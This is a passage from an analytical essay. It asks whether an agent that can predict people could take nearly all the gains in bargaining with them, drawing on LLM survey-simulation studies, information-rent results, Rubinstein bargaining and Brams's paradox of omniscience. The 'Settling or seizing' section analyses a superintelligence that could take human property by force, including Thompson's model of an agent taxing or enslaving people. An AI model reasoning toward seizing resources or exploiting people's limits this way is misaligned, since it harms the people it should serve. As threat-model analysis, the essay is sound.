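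In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and had it answer as each person would. They withheld the person's own answer to the question being tested. For comparison, they trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. The middle column below gives the percentage of survey answers that each method predicted correctly. The last column gives the average error in the games, as a fraction of the range of possible choices.

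| Method | Survey answers right | Error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Same forecast for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 with age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller trained model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, predictions based on basic facts about a person were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews and other survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. They also made the predictions more specific to each person. With only basic facts, the model's answers matched the actual person's 61% of the time and those of a simulation that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. With the interview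 and other survey answers, they matched the person's 73% of the time and the uninformed simulation's 64% of the time.

The model got some of these answers directly from the interview transcripts and inferred others. The transcripts contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and clues to the answers for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

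In the games, Opus 5.5 did about as well as a forecaster who predicts the average choice for everybody, and adding the interview and survey brought no improvement. The smaller trained model had a lower error, but it did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The five games tested whether people would share money, trust a stranger, repay trust, contribute to a common fund and cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. These choices are closer to bargaining than an opinion about religion is, although the games did not include the ultimatum game.

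Park and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call hyper-rationality. The model overestimated how often people would choose whatever earned them the most money. They suggest that interviews reveal the values people profess but not how people weigh those values against money or reputation. In the ultimatum game, an agent with this bias would predict that responders would accept $1, but many would refuse. Training replaced this bias with the opposite one, so the smaller model overestimated how generous people would be.

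### The noise ceiling

The participants gave the same survey answer on both occasions only 79.5% of the time. This inconsistency limits how accurate forecasts can be, and researchers call that limit a noise ceiling. Even a forecaster who knows someone very well will sometimes be wrong if that person wavers between two answers.

How often people repeat their own answers is a convenient estimate of this limit, but a forecaster can do better. If a woman accepts a certain offer nine times out of ten, and her refusals are random, a forecaster who always predicts acceptance is right 90% of the time, but her own answers on two occasions match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Her earlier answer is a worse guide than her general tendency because it may have been one of the rare refusals. If every question in the survey had only two possible answers, and everyone wavered equally on all of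 them, forecasts could be right about 88% of the time with an agreement rate of 79.5%. The real survey is more complicated, but the same reasoning applies.

What looks like chance may also have causes that the researchers did not record. The woman might refuse when she has slept badly or just argued with her brother. These refusals would look random to someone who knew only her past answers, but an agent that could hear the tiredness in her voice might predict some of them. The noise ceiling therefore limits forecasts based on a certain kind of information, and richer data could raise it. How far depends on how much of the wavering comes from things an agent could observe and how much comes from small events in the brain, the kind Aaronson discusses in his argument about freebits.

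Inconsistency matters less if it occurs far from the offers an agent is considering. For example, an agent can safely offer $4 to someone who wavers only over $3. The agent mainly needs to know which offers people waver over, and neither a survey score nor an average error across games shows this.

### Life outcomes and negotiations

The experiments so far involve short, simple choices, often for very small sums. Zhu and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents. Forecasts of what will happen in people's lives have been much less accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams used data on thousands of American families, collected from a child's birth onwards, to try to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The best forecast of grades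 accounted for about a fifth of the variation, and the best models did only slightly better than a simple model with a few variables.

Later work has helped explain this result without overturning it. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded in 2024 that researchers should expect many such outcomes to remain unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex methods. This is partly because years pass between the data and the outcome, and a death or a new job in that time can change it. A negotiator has an easier task, since the answer to an offer may come within a minute. But a family's decision about whether to sell its home may still depend on the same kinds of private events that the teams' data missed.

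*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) proposes a test in which a system negotiates with a person and forecasts whether that person will accept at a particular turn. The test would compare three forecasts: one based on the conversation so far, one based on the conversation and the system's next move, and one based only on the average acceptance rate of each move. If the forecast based on both the conversation and the move is more accurate than the one based on averages, the conversation must have revealed something about this person. If it is also more accurate than the forecast based on the conversation alone, knowing the move must help too.

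The proposed measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for anything else. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the person accepts and 0.64 if they refuse, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The proposal would directly test the second premise in bargaining, but it does not yet include results.

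Other studies replace the people with software. In one experiment in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), the language model Qwen3.7 Flash played both buyer and seller in 432 negotiations, of which 180 ended in agreement. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a program decides the counterpart's action and price, and a language model only puts the decision into words. Researchers using these designs can control what each side wants and repeat a negotiation many times, but they can't measure how well anyone predicts a person's response rule.

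### What a far more capable agent could add

A far more capable agent could use every method described above, so present accuracy is a lower bound on what it could achieve. The measurements are less informative about how much better it would do. In Park and colleagues' study, decision trees, a much simpler technique than a language model, got 72.6% of the survey answers right after training on other participants' answers. Opus 5.5 got 72.8% without that training. The model's broad knowledge of people was therefore about as useful as other people's answers to the same question. This suggests that a lack of information about the individual may limit forecasts more than a lack of intelligence does.

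More of the same information might not help much, however. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth still provided about three quarters of the accuracy gained by adding the full interview to the basic facts. An agent may therefore learn nearly as much about your opinions from a short conversation as from a long one.

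Park and colleagues used an interview that other researchers had written to cover people's lives in general. A capable agent could instead ask about the last time you sold something, make you small offers and see which ones you refused. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) combines a psychological theory with machine learning, and the resulting model predicts choices in unfamiliar experiments better than direct extrapolation from the data does. An agent with a better theory of people might likewise need fewer observations of you. Nobody has measured how well either approach would predict people's choices in bargaining.

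Participants in these studies also played against other people or answered questions with no opponent. None faced the situation the argument depends on, a one-time bargain over something they could not bear to lose with an agent they knew could predict them. To learn whether people respond differently to such an agent, researchers would have to tell participants that they face a good predictor and record which offers they refuse.

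## What a negotiator gains from knowing the other side's limits

The third premise is that a party who can predict the other side's responses can offer the least the other side will accept. How much the party gains from this depends on what it would have earned by guessing.

### The value of a forecast

Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide in the ultimatum game, and the responder's acceptance threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $5. If the proposer offers *x* dollars, up to 5, the responder accepts with probability *x*/5, and the proposer then keeps 10 − *x*. On average the proposer earns

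(*x*/5) × (10 − *x*) = 2*x* − *x*²/5

The slope of this expression is 2 − 2*x*/5, which stays positive until *x* reaches 5. An offer of $3 earns $4.20 on average, an offer of $4 earns $4.80, and an offer of $5 earns $5 every time. Offering more than $5 only reduces the proposer's share, because the responder always accepts $5. A proposer that cannot predict the responder therefore does best to offer half, even if it cares nothing about fairness.

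A proposer who foresees each responder's threshold offers exactly that amount. The thresholds average $2.50, so this proposer keeps $7.50 on average, which is $2.50 more than it would keep without foresight. That is a large gain but well short of "almost everything", because some responders reject anything below $4 or $5, and the proposer still has to pay them that much.

Real forecasts also contain errors. Suppose the proposer estimates the threshold at *e* dollars, and the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a dollar of *e*. The proposer offers *e* + *a*, where *a* is a safety margin of at most a dollar. The responder accepts with probability (1 + *a*)/2, so the proposer earns an average of

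(1 + *a*) × (10 − *e* − *a*) / 2

This rises with *a* as long as 2*a* is less than 9 − *e*, which is true for every margin up to the full dollar because *e* is never more than 5. The proposer should therefore add the whole dollar, which guarantees acceptance and leaves it with 9 − *e*. If its estimates average $2.50, it keeps $6.50 on average.

The margin is worth adding because offering a dollar too much costs a dollar, while offering a cent too little loses the whole deal. A proposer who estimates the other side's minimum at $2.50 and offers exactly that will be refused half the time and earn only $3.75 on average. It would do better to ignore its estimate and offer $5. In this example, each extra dollar of possible error costs the proposer a dollar, until the error reaches $2.50 either way. The other side's minimum could then be anywhere from $0 to $5, so the proposer is back to offering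 half.

### Information rent

A responder who would have accepted $1 gets $5 from a proposer who cannot predict that limit. Economists call the extra $4 an information rent, which is what a party gains because the other side does not know its limit. A responder whose limit is $5 earns no rent. The average rent is $2.50, so a proposer who can predict the limit earns $2.50 more on average. The two reach a deal in either case, so prediction only moves money from the responder to the proposer.

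The people who would accept the least therefore have the most to lose from being predicted. Someone who badly needs $1 will get a better offer from a proposer who has to allow for prouder responders than from one who can see the need. Someone with a high threshold has less to lose because they would get little above it anyway, whether the threshold comes from pride, a good alternative or a deliberate decision to hold it high.

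*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) showed that hidden limits earn money under any bargaining procedure. A seller who would part with a lamp for $40 can always behave like a seller who wants at least $41. She would then earn what that seller earns, plus an extra dollar whenever a sale takes place, because giving up the lamp costs her a dollar less. Unless the procedure gives her at least that much for behaving like a $40 seller, she will imitate the $41 seller. The $41 seller can likewise imitate a $42 seller, and so on up to the highest limit a seller could have. The $40 seller's rent, which is the profit she makes because her limit is hidden, is the sum of these one-dollar gains, each multiplied by the chance that the imitated seller makes a sale.

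If an agent can predict a seller's limit and already knows it is $40, she can't convince the agent that it is $41. The agent therefore doesn't need to pay her extra to keep her from pretending.

### Deals that fail because limits are hidden

In the ultimatum example, both sides knew from the start that a deal was possible. Negotiators often do not know this, and hidden limits can then prevent deals that would have helped both sides.

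Suppose a seller owns a lamp that a buyer might want. Each knows what the lamp is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. Half the time, the buyer values the lamp more than the seller does, so a sale is worthwhile. The difference in those cases averages about $33.33. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain across all cases, including those with no sale, would be half that, or about $16.67.

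Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, because of information rents, no procedure can make every worthwhile sale happen if both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider puts in money. Their result applies whenever the ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range is possible. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes a procedure in which the buyer pays the seller's stated value and the seller receives the buyer's. Honesty is then the best policy for both, because neither can improve their own price by lying. But if the lamp is worth $30 to the seller and $80 to the buyer, the buyer pays $30, the seller receives $80, and somebody else has to supply the other $50. In the example with values between 0 and 1, the smallest subsidy that would make every worthwhile sale happen is 1/6 on average, as much as the whole gain from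 trade.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure here completes only the sales in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The chance of such a gap is (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, and these gaps average 1/2. The average gain is therefore 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, or about $14.06. The pair lose 16% of what they could have gained because of private information.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus $25, and the buyer bids two thirds of his plus $8.33. If the seller values the lamp at $40 and the buyer values it at $60, she asks for $51.67 and he bids $48.33, so they make no sale, although a price of $50 would have left each of them $10 better off. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in 7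 cases out of 32, the two sides can tell from the prices that a sale would benefit them both, but the rules forbid it. They must be willing to walk away from that sale, because if they expected a second chance, they would write down different prices.

Prediction could allow these sales to go through, because a buyer who can see the seller's value doesn't have to pay her to reveal it. If the two then complete every worthwhile sale and split the gain evenly, each gets $8.33 on average, compared with $7.03 under the best procedure without prediction. The seller gains from being predicted as long as she keeps more than about 42% of the larger total.

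She may not keep that much if the buyer sets the price. Suppose he makes a single offer that she can only accept or refuse. If he can't see her value, an offer of *p* succeeds with probability *p*, and he does best to offer half of what the lamp is worth to him. On average he earns $8.33 and she earns $4.17. If he can see her value, he offers exactly that amount whenever the lamp is worth more to him than to her. He then earns the full $16.67 on average, and she gains nothing. Half of his extra $8.33 comes from her, and half from sales that would otherwise have failed.

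How much prediction could add to the total depends on what values each side might have. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always captures at least half of the full gains, provided the two values are independent. It also gives cases where the procedure captures barely more than half. Removing private information can therefore at most double what the best procedure yields, though it could add more for negotiators who use a worse one. The loss is often smaller than half. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) puts the worst case at 8/9 of the full gains when the buyer and the seller each have only two possible values. The worst case is about 72.5% under the common assumption that, as a price rises, the buyers still willing to pay drop out at a rate that never slows.

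Hidden values need not prevent a deal when both sides already know that one is worthwhile. If both know that a lamp is worth at most $40 to the seller and at least $60 to the buyer, they can agree on $50 without learning anything more. Ausubel and colleagues point out that deals also need not fail when the two sides are unsure only about each other's patience. So when an agent and a person both clearly stand to gain from an exchange, the agent's foresight mostly changes how much each of them gets. It helps the person only if the two might otherwise have missed the deal and the agent shares some of the gain.

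### Bargaining when both sides know everything

Premise 3 also assumes that the least a person will accept is low. It can be low in the ultimatum game, because the responder never makes an offer. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied a game in which the responder can also make offers and neither side has private information.

Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Whoever refuses a proposal makes the next one, with no limit on the number of rounds. A share is worth less to a player the later it arrives, and the player's discount factor is the fraction of its value that remains after one round of delay. For a player with a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar that arrives one round later is worth 90 cents now. The discount factor is *d1* for the player who proposes first and *d2* for the second player, and each player knows both.

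Let *x* be the share the first player gets when proposing, and *y* the share the second player gets when proposing. If the second player refuses, she gets *y* one round later, which is worth *d2* × *y* to her now. The first player has to offer her that much and need not offer more, so *x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d1* × *x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives

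*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, of the pie. Rubinstein proved that under his assumptions this is the only outcome in which neither player relies on a threat they would not want to carry out. The players reach agreement in the first round.

These players can predict each other perfectly, yet they divide the pie almost evenly. The first player knows the second player's threshold exactly but cannot lower it, because it depends on what she would get by refusing and making her own proposal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) observe in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that models in which only one side makes offers give that side all the bargaining power. Part of the proposer's apparent reward for foresight in the ultimatum game therefore comes from the other player being unable to make a counteroffer.

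Differences in patience matter much more in this model than who goes first. If the first proposer's discount factor is 0.99 and the other player's is still 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92 of the surplus. If the impatient player goes first instead, the patient one still gets 0.91. A very patient agent could thus take about nine tenths of the surplus from a person even if the two knew equally much about each other.

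Patience can have an even larger effect if each round of delay costs a fixed amount. Rubinstein showed that the first proposer then gets everything if their cost is lower, however small the difference. Suppose an agent and a person are dividing $10, and each refusal costs the agent one cent and the person two. If the agent goes first, it gets the whole $10, because each refusal costs the person a cent more and nothing limits the number of rounds. If the person goes first, they get one cent.

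People do not follow this formula exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. To explain how much opening proposals changed from one game to the next, the researchers had to allow for a tendency to refuse unfair offers. A patient agent facing someone with that tendency would have to offer more than the formula requires.

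The formula also becomes less informative when both sides are extremely patient. Binmore and colleagues consider two equally patient players who can divide a dollar only into whole cents. If their discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. A cent is then worth more than the loss from waiting a round, so a player who expects a certain share has no reason to accept a cent less. As in Slepnev's demand game, the result depends on what each player expects the other to insist on.

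### Separating prediction from power

Measuring how much prediction adds to an agent's share requires an estimate of what the agent would have received without it.

In 1950, John Nash proposed a rule for how two bargainers would divide the gains from a deal. He assumed that both were fully rational and "equal in bargaining skill", and chose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. When they are dividing money and each values every extra dollar equally, they split the surplus in half.

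Suppose a predictor and another party are dividing $100. If the predictor could get $60 elsewhere and the other party $10, a deal creates a surplus of $30. Nash's solution gives the predictor $75, the share *x* that maximises (*x* − 60) × (90 − *x*). A predictor that took the whole surplus would get $90. The table shows the same calculation for two other pairs of outside options.

| Predictor's outside option | Other party's outside option | Predictor's share under Nash's solution | Share if it takes the whole surplus | Added by prediction |
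|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| $60 | $10 | $75 | $90 | $15 |
| $95 | $0 | $97.50 | $100 | $2.50 |

The predictor in the last row gets all $100, but it would have gotten $97.50 without foresight. Prediction can add less money when the predictor's outside option is stronger. These gains are upper limits because they assume the other party would accept an offer no better than no deal.

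Nash's solution is only one possible baseline. Binmore and colleagues show that in alternating-offers bargaining, an outside option matters only if it is better than what its owner would get by bargaining without it. Two equally patient players who exchange offers quickly would split the $100 evenly if neither had an outside option. If one can get $60 elsewhere, the other only has to match that, so the split becomes $60 and $40, and the other player's $10 option has no effect. A predictor who then took the whole surplus would gain $30 from prediction instead of $15. In the last row, it would gain $5 instead of $2.50, so prediction still adds least where the predictor is strongest.

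### Settling or seizing

A superintelligence that could take people's property by force would be in a position like the one in the last row of the table. Its outside option would be the value of everything it could seize, minus whatever it would lose or use up in seizing it.

Some forum writers expect a far more capable agent to settle with people, arguing that conflict usually leaves both sides worse off than an agreement would. Rational parties may still fight if one misjudges the other's strength, if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal, or if they want something they cannot divide, but these writers doubt that any of these conditions would apply. They have a point about misjudgment, since an agent that can model people well is unlikely to misjudge what they could do to it. People might still misjudge the agent, however. It could demonstrate its abilities, but the demonstration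 might itself do harm or reveal something the agent would rather hide. Whether either side could trust the other's promises is a separate problem.

Other forum writers grant that a settlement is likely but argue that it could still be very bad for people. The agent has no reason to accept less than it could get by force, so the most people can obtain is what the agent would lose by using force. Suppose everything is worth 100, and seizing it would make the agent lose 3 and leave people with nothing. The agent's outside option is then 97, and a deal creates a surplus of only 3. Nash's solution gives people half of that, or 1.5, and an agent that could predict their limits might take the 1.5 as well. The calculation doesn't ensure that people could live on 1.5, or even on 3. They could get more by increasing the agent's losses from seizure, for instance by being able to destroy things it wants.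 But the agent might become stronger over time, which would reduce those losses and how much people could ask for.

In this argument the agent compares a deal with a single seizure. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) looks at what the agent would lose after a seizure. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants the zinc that people produce, then weakens the humans' position over four cases.

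At first, governments can still punish theft. If punishing the agent would harm people less than accepting the loss, they will punish it, and the agent buys its zinc to avoid the penalty.

In the next case, the agent is too strong to punish, but people can move to territory that a rival superintelligence controls. If the agent steals everything it can, many will leave. A sufficiently patient agent takes less so that people stay.

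In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The agent still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose everything have little incentive to produce more. Suppose it can either steal an amount *S* once and a smaller amount *s* in every later period, or collect a tax *T* in every period. If its discount factor is *d*, the tax is worth *T*/(1 − *d*) in total, and stealing is worth *S* + *d* × *s*/(1 − *d*). The agent prefers the tax if

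*d* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if stealing yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while the tax yields 40 a year, the agent will collect the tax as long as *d* is at least 2/3. Thompson expects a digital agent to be patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

In the last case, the agent has only one opportunity to take anything. If people produced a large amount of zinc, the agent would steal it all, so they produce only enough for themselves, which makes theft hardly worth the effort. If the agent wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will pay if its discount factor is at least what it gets by ignoring people divided by what it gets from trade. If ignoring them is worth 20 and trade is worth 25, the discount factor has to be at least 0.8.

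Thompson concludes that the agent takes everything only if punishment, escape and patience all fail to restrain it. The outcome can still be grim when it takes less, and he accepts that his third case could describe slavery, with an owner who feeds and educates people to make them more productive.

His conclusion depends on the assumption that the agent's income falls after it steals. If the agent could instead use the seized land and mines to run machines that produced more than the tax did, *s* would be larger than *T*, no discount factor below 1 would satisfy the condition, and greater patience would make seizure more attractive. Thompson argues that an agent with better uses for its computing power would do better to leave mining to people. That would give the agent a reason to want people's labour, but people also use land, energy and food, and his model omits what the agent could do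 with those.

The agent in Thompson's model would need to predict people's behavior to set the tax, although the model does not include prediction. The tax has to leave people just enough that they keep producing, and this amount works like an acceptance threshold for a whole population. If the agent took slightly too much, it would lose future output, much as a proposer who offers slightly too little loses the deal. An agent that was unsure of this amount would do well to leave people more than that, which accurate prediction would make unnecessary.

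## When being predictable helps the weaker side

The fourth premise is that a person cannot benefit from being predictable. This holds in rock-paper-scissors, where a player always loses if the opponent predicts their move. It can fail in bargaining, and in some models the party whose behavior the other side can predict gets nearly the whole surplus.

### Matching pennies and the private coin

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins $1 from the second if the sides match and pays $1 if they differ. Suppose the first player predicts the second player's choice with accuracy *a* and shows whatever it predicts. It wins a dollar with probability *a* and loses one with probability 1 − *a*, so its average winnings per round, in dollars, are

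*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

An accuracy of 60% earns 20 cents a round, and perfect accuracy earns the full dollar.

The second player can protect herself by tossing a coin and showing whichever side lands up. If the predictor cannot see the toss, or anything that determines it, its accuracy falls to one half and its average winnings fall to zero. A random-looking list that she memorised last week would not help against an agent that could read her memory. She loses nothing if the predictor knows that she is tossing a coin, because that doesn't reveal how the coin will land. If the predictor knows that the coin lands heads 55% of the time, however, it can show heads every round and win 10 cents on average.

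In Slepnev's demand game, hiding her move this way would cost her money. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to write 5 or 9, and the agent knows this but not how the coin lands. Writing 1 would earn the agent $1 for certain, while writing 5 earns it $5 half the time, or $2.50 on average, so it writes 5. She then gets $5 if she writes 5 and nothing if she writes 9, so she also averages $2.50. If she had written 9 without tossing a coin and the agent had foreseen it, she would have received $9.

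Fortnow and Whang (1994), in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, identify a difference between games that explains this. In matching pennies, the first player can win a dollar whatever the second player shows, so the second player cannot reward or punish the first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most a player can get depends on the other player's move. With the paper's payoffs, it is 4 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. In the demand game, too, the most the agent can get is whatever the person leaves.

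### Schelling on commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. One of his examples is a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because he would say so whether or not it was true. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying, because he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she has to accept it.

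The buyer's bet works only if the seller learns of it and believes it before she takes a position of her own. If nobody can reach her, he has restricted himself for nothing. Schelling also recognised that both sides might commit themselves at once. If the seller had made a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000, there would be no price that both could afford to accept.

A person can communicate a commitment more easily to an agent that can predict them. They don't need a certificate or a witness, because the agent can find out directly whether they will give way. They may not need a bet either. If the agent foresees that the person will write 9, it can treat the 9 as already written, even though nothing prevents the person from writing 5. The person is then in the same position as a player who moved first while the other watched.

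Moving first in full view hurts a player in matching pennies but helps in the demand game. In both games, the predictor chooses its best response to the move it foresees. Its best response to heads in matching pennies takes a dollar from the other player, while its best response to a demand of 9 in the demand game gives the other player $9. A predictor can also see through bluffs. A buyer who only pretends to have made the bet might fool an ordinary seller, but not one who can predict what he would do if she refused to lower the price.

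### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Brams applied this reasoning to the game of Chicken in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983). One player, SB (for "superior being"), always foresees what the other player, P, will choose. The table ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with SB's rank first.

| | P swerves | P keeps going |
|---|---|---|
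| SB swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| SB keeps going | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If P swerves, SB foresees this and keeps going, because it prefers 4 to 3. P then gets 2. If P keeps going, SB foresees this and swerves, because it prefers 2 to 1, and P gets 4. So if P knows that SB has this foresight, P keeps going and gets its best outcome, while SB gets its second-worst.

This works only if P knows about SB's foresight. If P thinks SB is an ordinary opponent, P may swerve for fear of a crash, which gives SB its best outcome. SB is therefore better off keeping its ability secret. In the argument about a far more capable agent, people usually know or suspect that the agent can predict them, so they are in the same position as a P who knows about SB's foresight.

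There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams finds six, including Chicken, in which SB's omniscience, when P knows about it, gives P the best outcome and SB an inferior one. In two more, P gets its second-best outcome and SB does worse than P, although both would have preferred a different outcome. So foresight does not backfire this way in most of these games.

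Foresight can leave both sides worse off. Suppose a merchant is deciding whether to open a shop in a town whose ruler can foresee the decision. The merchant does best if the shop opens and the ruler is honest, and worst if the shop opens and the ruler seizes the goods. The ruler does best by seizing the goods, and second-best by being honest with an open shop. If the merchant stays away, the ruler does better to be honest than to prepare a seizure. The merchant knows that the ruler would foresee the shop's opening and seize the goods, so the merchant stays away. Both would have done better with an open shop and an honest ruler, but the ruler would have needed a way to commit to honesty.

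Brams proposed changing the rules to help SB. In his theory of moves, the players' first choices only determine where the game starts. They can then take turns changing their choices until neither wants to move again. Suppose Chicken starts with SB swerving and P driving straight. SB can switch to driving straight, which gives both players their worst outcome. P then prefers to swerve, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2, and SB stops there with 4. A far-sighted P knows that driving straight could lead to this, so it has less reason to try for 4.

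The outcome in which both swerve is stable under these rules. If SB kept going instead, to get 4, P would respond by keeping going too. SB would then swerve to escape its worst outcome, and P would stop there with 4, leaving SB with its second-worst outcome instead of its second-best. P has the same reason not to leave the outcome in which both swerve.

Jordan, in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), disagrees that this resolves the paradox. He argues that it has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once, and that other divine properties can also put a player at a disadvantage. He does find that omniscience can help when players each try to do what is best for the others. Such players can all end up worse off, like two friends who each leave the last seat for the other and both stand, but an omniscient player would avoid this.

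Brams's rules fit conflicts better when the players can still change course after reaching a bad outcome. A strike is bad for both the workers and the firm, but either side can end it at any time, so each can use a period of the worst outcome to pressure the other. Drivers whose cars have collided cannot go back and swerve. The demand game also gives players no chance to change course, because they submit their demands only once. An agent that foresees a demand for 9 has no later move that could change it.

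### A simple machine against an unlimited opponent

Brams assumes that one player has foresight from the start. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study a player who can acquire it by observing the other side. Two players repeat the same game forever, and each cares about the long-run average payoff. One player must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. For example, a machine that copies the opponent's previous move in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The other player has no limits on memory or calculation.

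Gilboa and Samet require the automaton to be connected, meaning that the opponent can move it from any state to any other. As Fortnow and Whang explain, this excludes "vengeful" machines that punish an early move forever. One such machine might cooperate forever if the opponent's first move is to cooperate and defect forever otherwise, while another does the reverse. An opponent who doesn't know which machine it faces has no first move that is right for both.

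The unlimited player has a dominant strategy against connected automata, meaning one that does at least as well as any other against every such machine. The player tries out moves until it has worked out how the machine behaves, and plays the best response from then on. Mistakes made while learning don't lower the player's long-run average payoff, because the learning ends and no mistake permanently rules out a better state.

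The weaker player can exploit this strategy if she chooses the machine. She knows that her opponent will work out how it behaves and then play the best response to it, so she can choose a machine against which the best response is the one she wants. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail" in their paper, which is subtitled *The Tyranny of the Weak*.

*Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) describes how to build such a machine for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of its states form a cycle that produces the split its owner wants, and the other half are for punishment. In Fortnow and Whang's version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a ten-state machine has a cycle of cooperating twice and then defecting three times. If the opponent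 always cooperates, the payoffs are as follows.

| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's move | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect | |
| Machine's payoff | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Opponent's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

If the opponent ever defects, the machine enters its punishment states and defects until the opponent has cooperated five times in a row. An opponent who always defects gets 1 a round. An opponent who cooperates once and then defects gets 3 + 4 = 7 over those two rounds, but must then cooperate for five rounds and earn nothing to restart the cycle, which also averages 1 a round. The opponent's best response is to cooperate in every round, for an average of 1.2. Compared with constant defection, which gives each side 1 a round, the machine's owner gains 2.6 and the opponent gains 0.2. The owner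 gets about 93% of the surplus even though the opponent has unlimited computing power.

She can do this without understanding the opponent in detail, as long as she knows that it will learn how the machine behaves and then make its best response. But the result depends on the order of the choices. Her machine is fixed and the opponent adapts to it, while the opponent has no fixed rule that she has to adapt to.

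In a zero-sum game, the advantage reverses. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can then hold the owner of any finite automaton, connected or not, to the payoff she could guarantee herself with a single fixed move. In matching pennies, she loses a dollar a round in the long run. Once the opponent has worked out her automaton, it can predict her every move, and the automaton cannot make matching her less profitable.

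### How large a computing advantage has to be

The learning in Gilboa and Samet's result can take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects until the opponent plays a secret sequence of moves. The machine then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects, which gives the opponent 4 points a round. Before finding the sequence, the opponent gets at most 1 point a round. A machine with 21 states can hold a sequence of 20 moves, and there are just over a million such sequences. For any search method, some sequence will take more than a million rounds to find, and each extra state doubles this number. Greater intelligence does not shorten the search, because the machine's behaviour gives no clues until the sequence is complete.

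Matching pennies is much easier to learn. Fortnow and Whang give a method that beats every finite automaton after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with its number of states. The opponent repeats a test sequence, works out the automaton's state from its responses, and then builds up a string of winning moves from there. Each loss reveals something about the automaton. The automaton cannot withhold a reward until the opponent finds the right sequence, because a correct guess always wins a dollar.

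The difference is even greater against programs more powerful than finite automata. Fortnow and Whang consider programs that run in polynomial time, a standard definition of practical computation. One such program for the Prisoner's Dilemma holds every opponent that is a computer program to an average payoff of 2.5, although a strategy no computer could run would earn 4. In matching pennies, a single computer program eventually beats every polynomial-time opponent. It assumes its opponent is the first program on a list and moves to the next each time it loses, until it reaches the right one.

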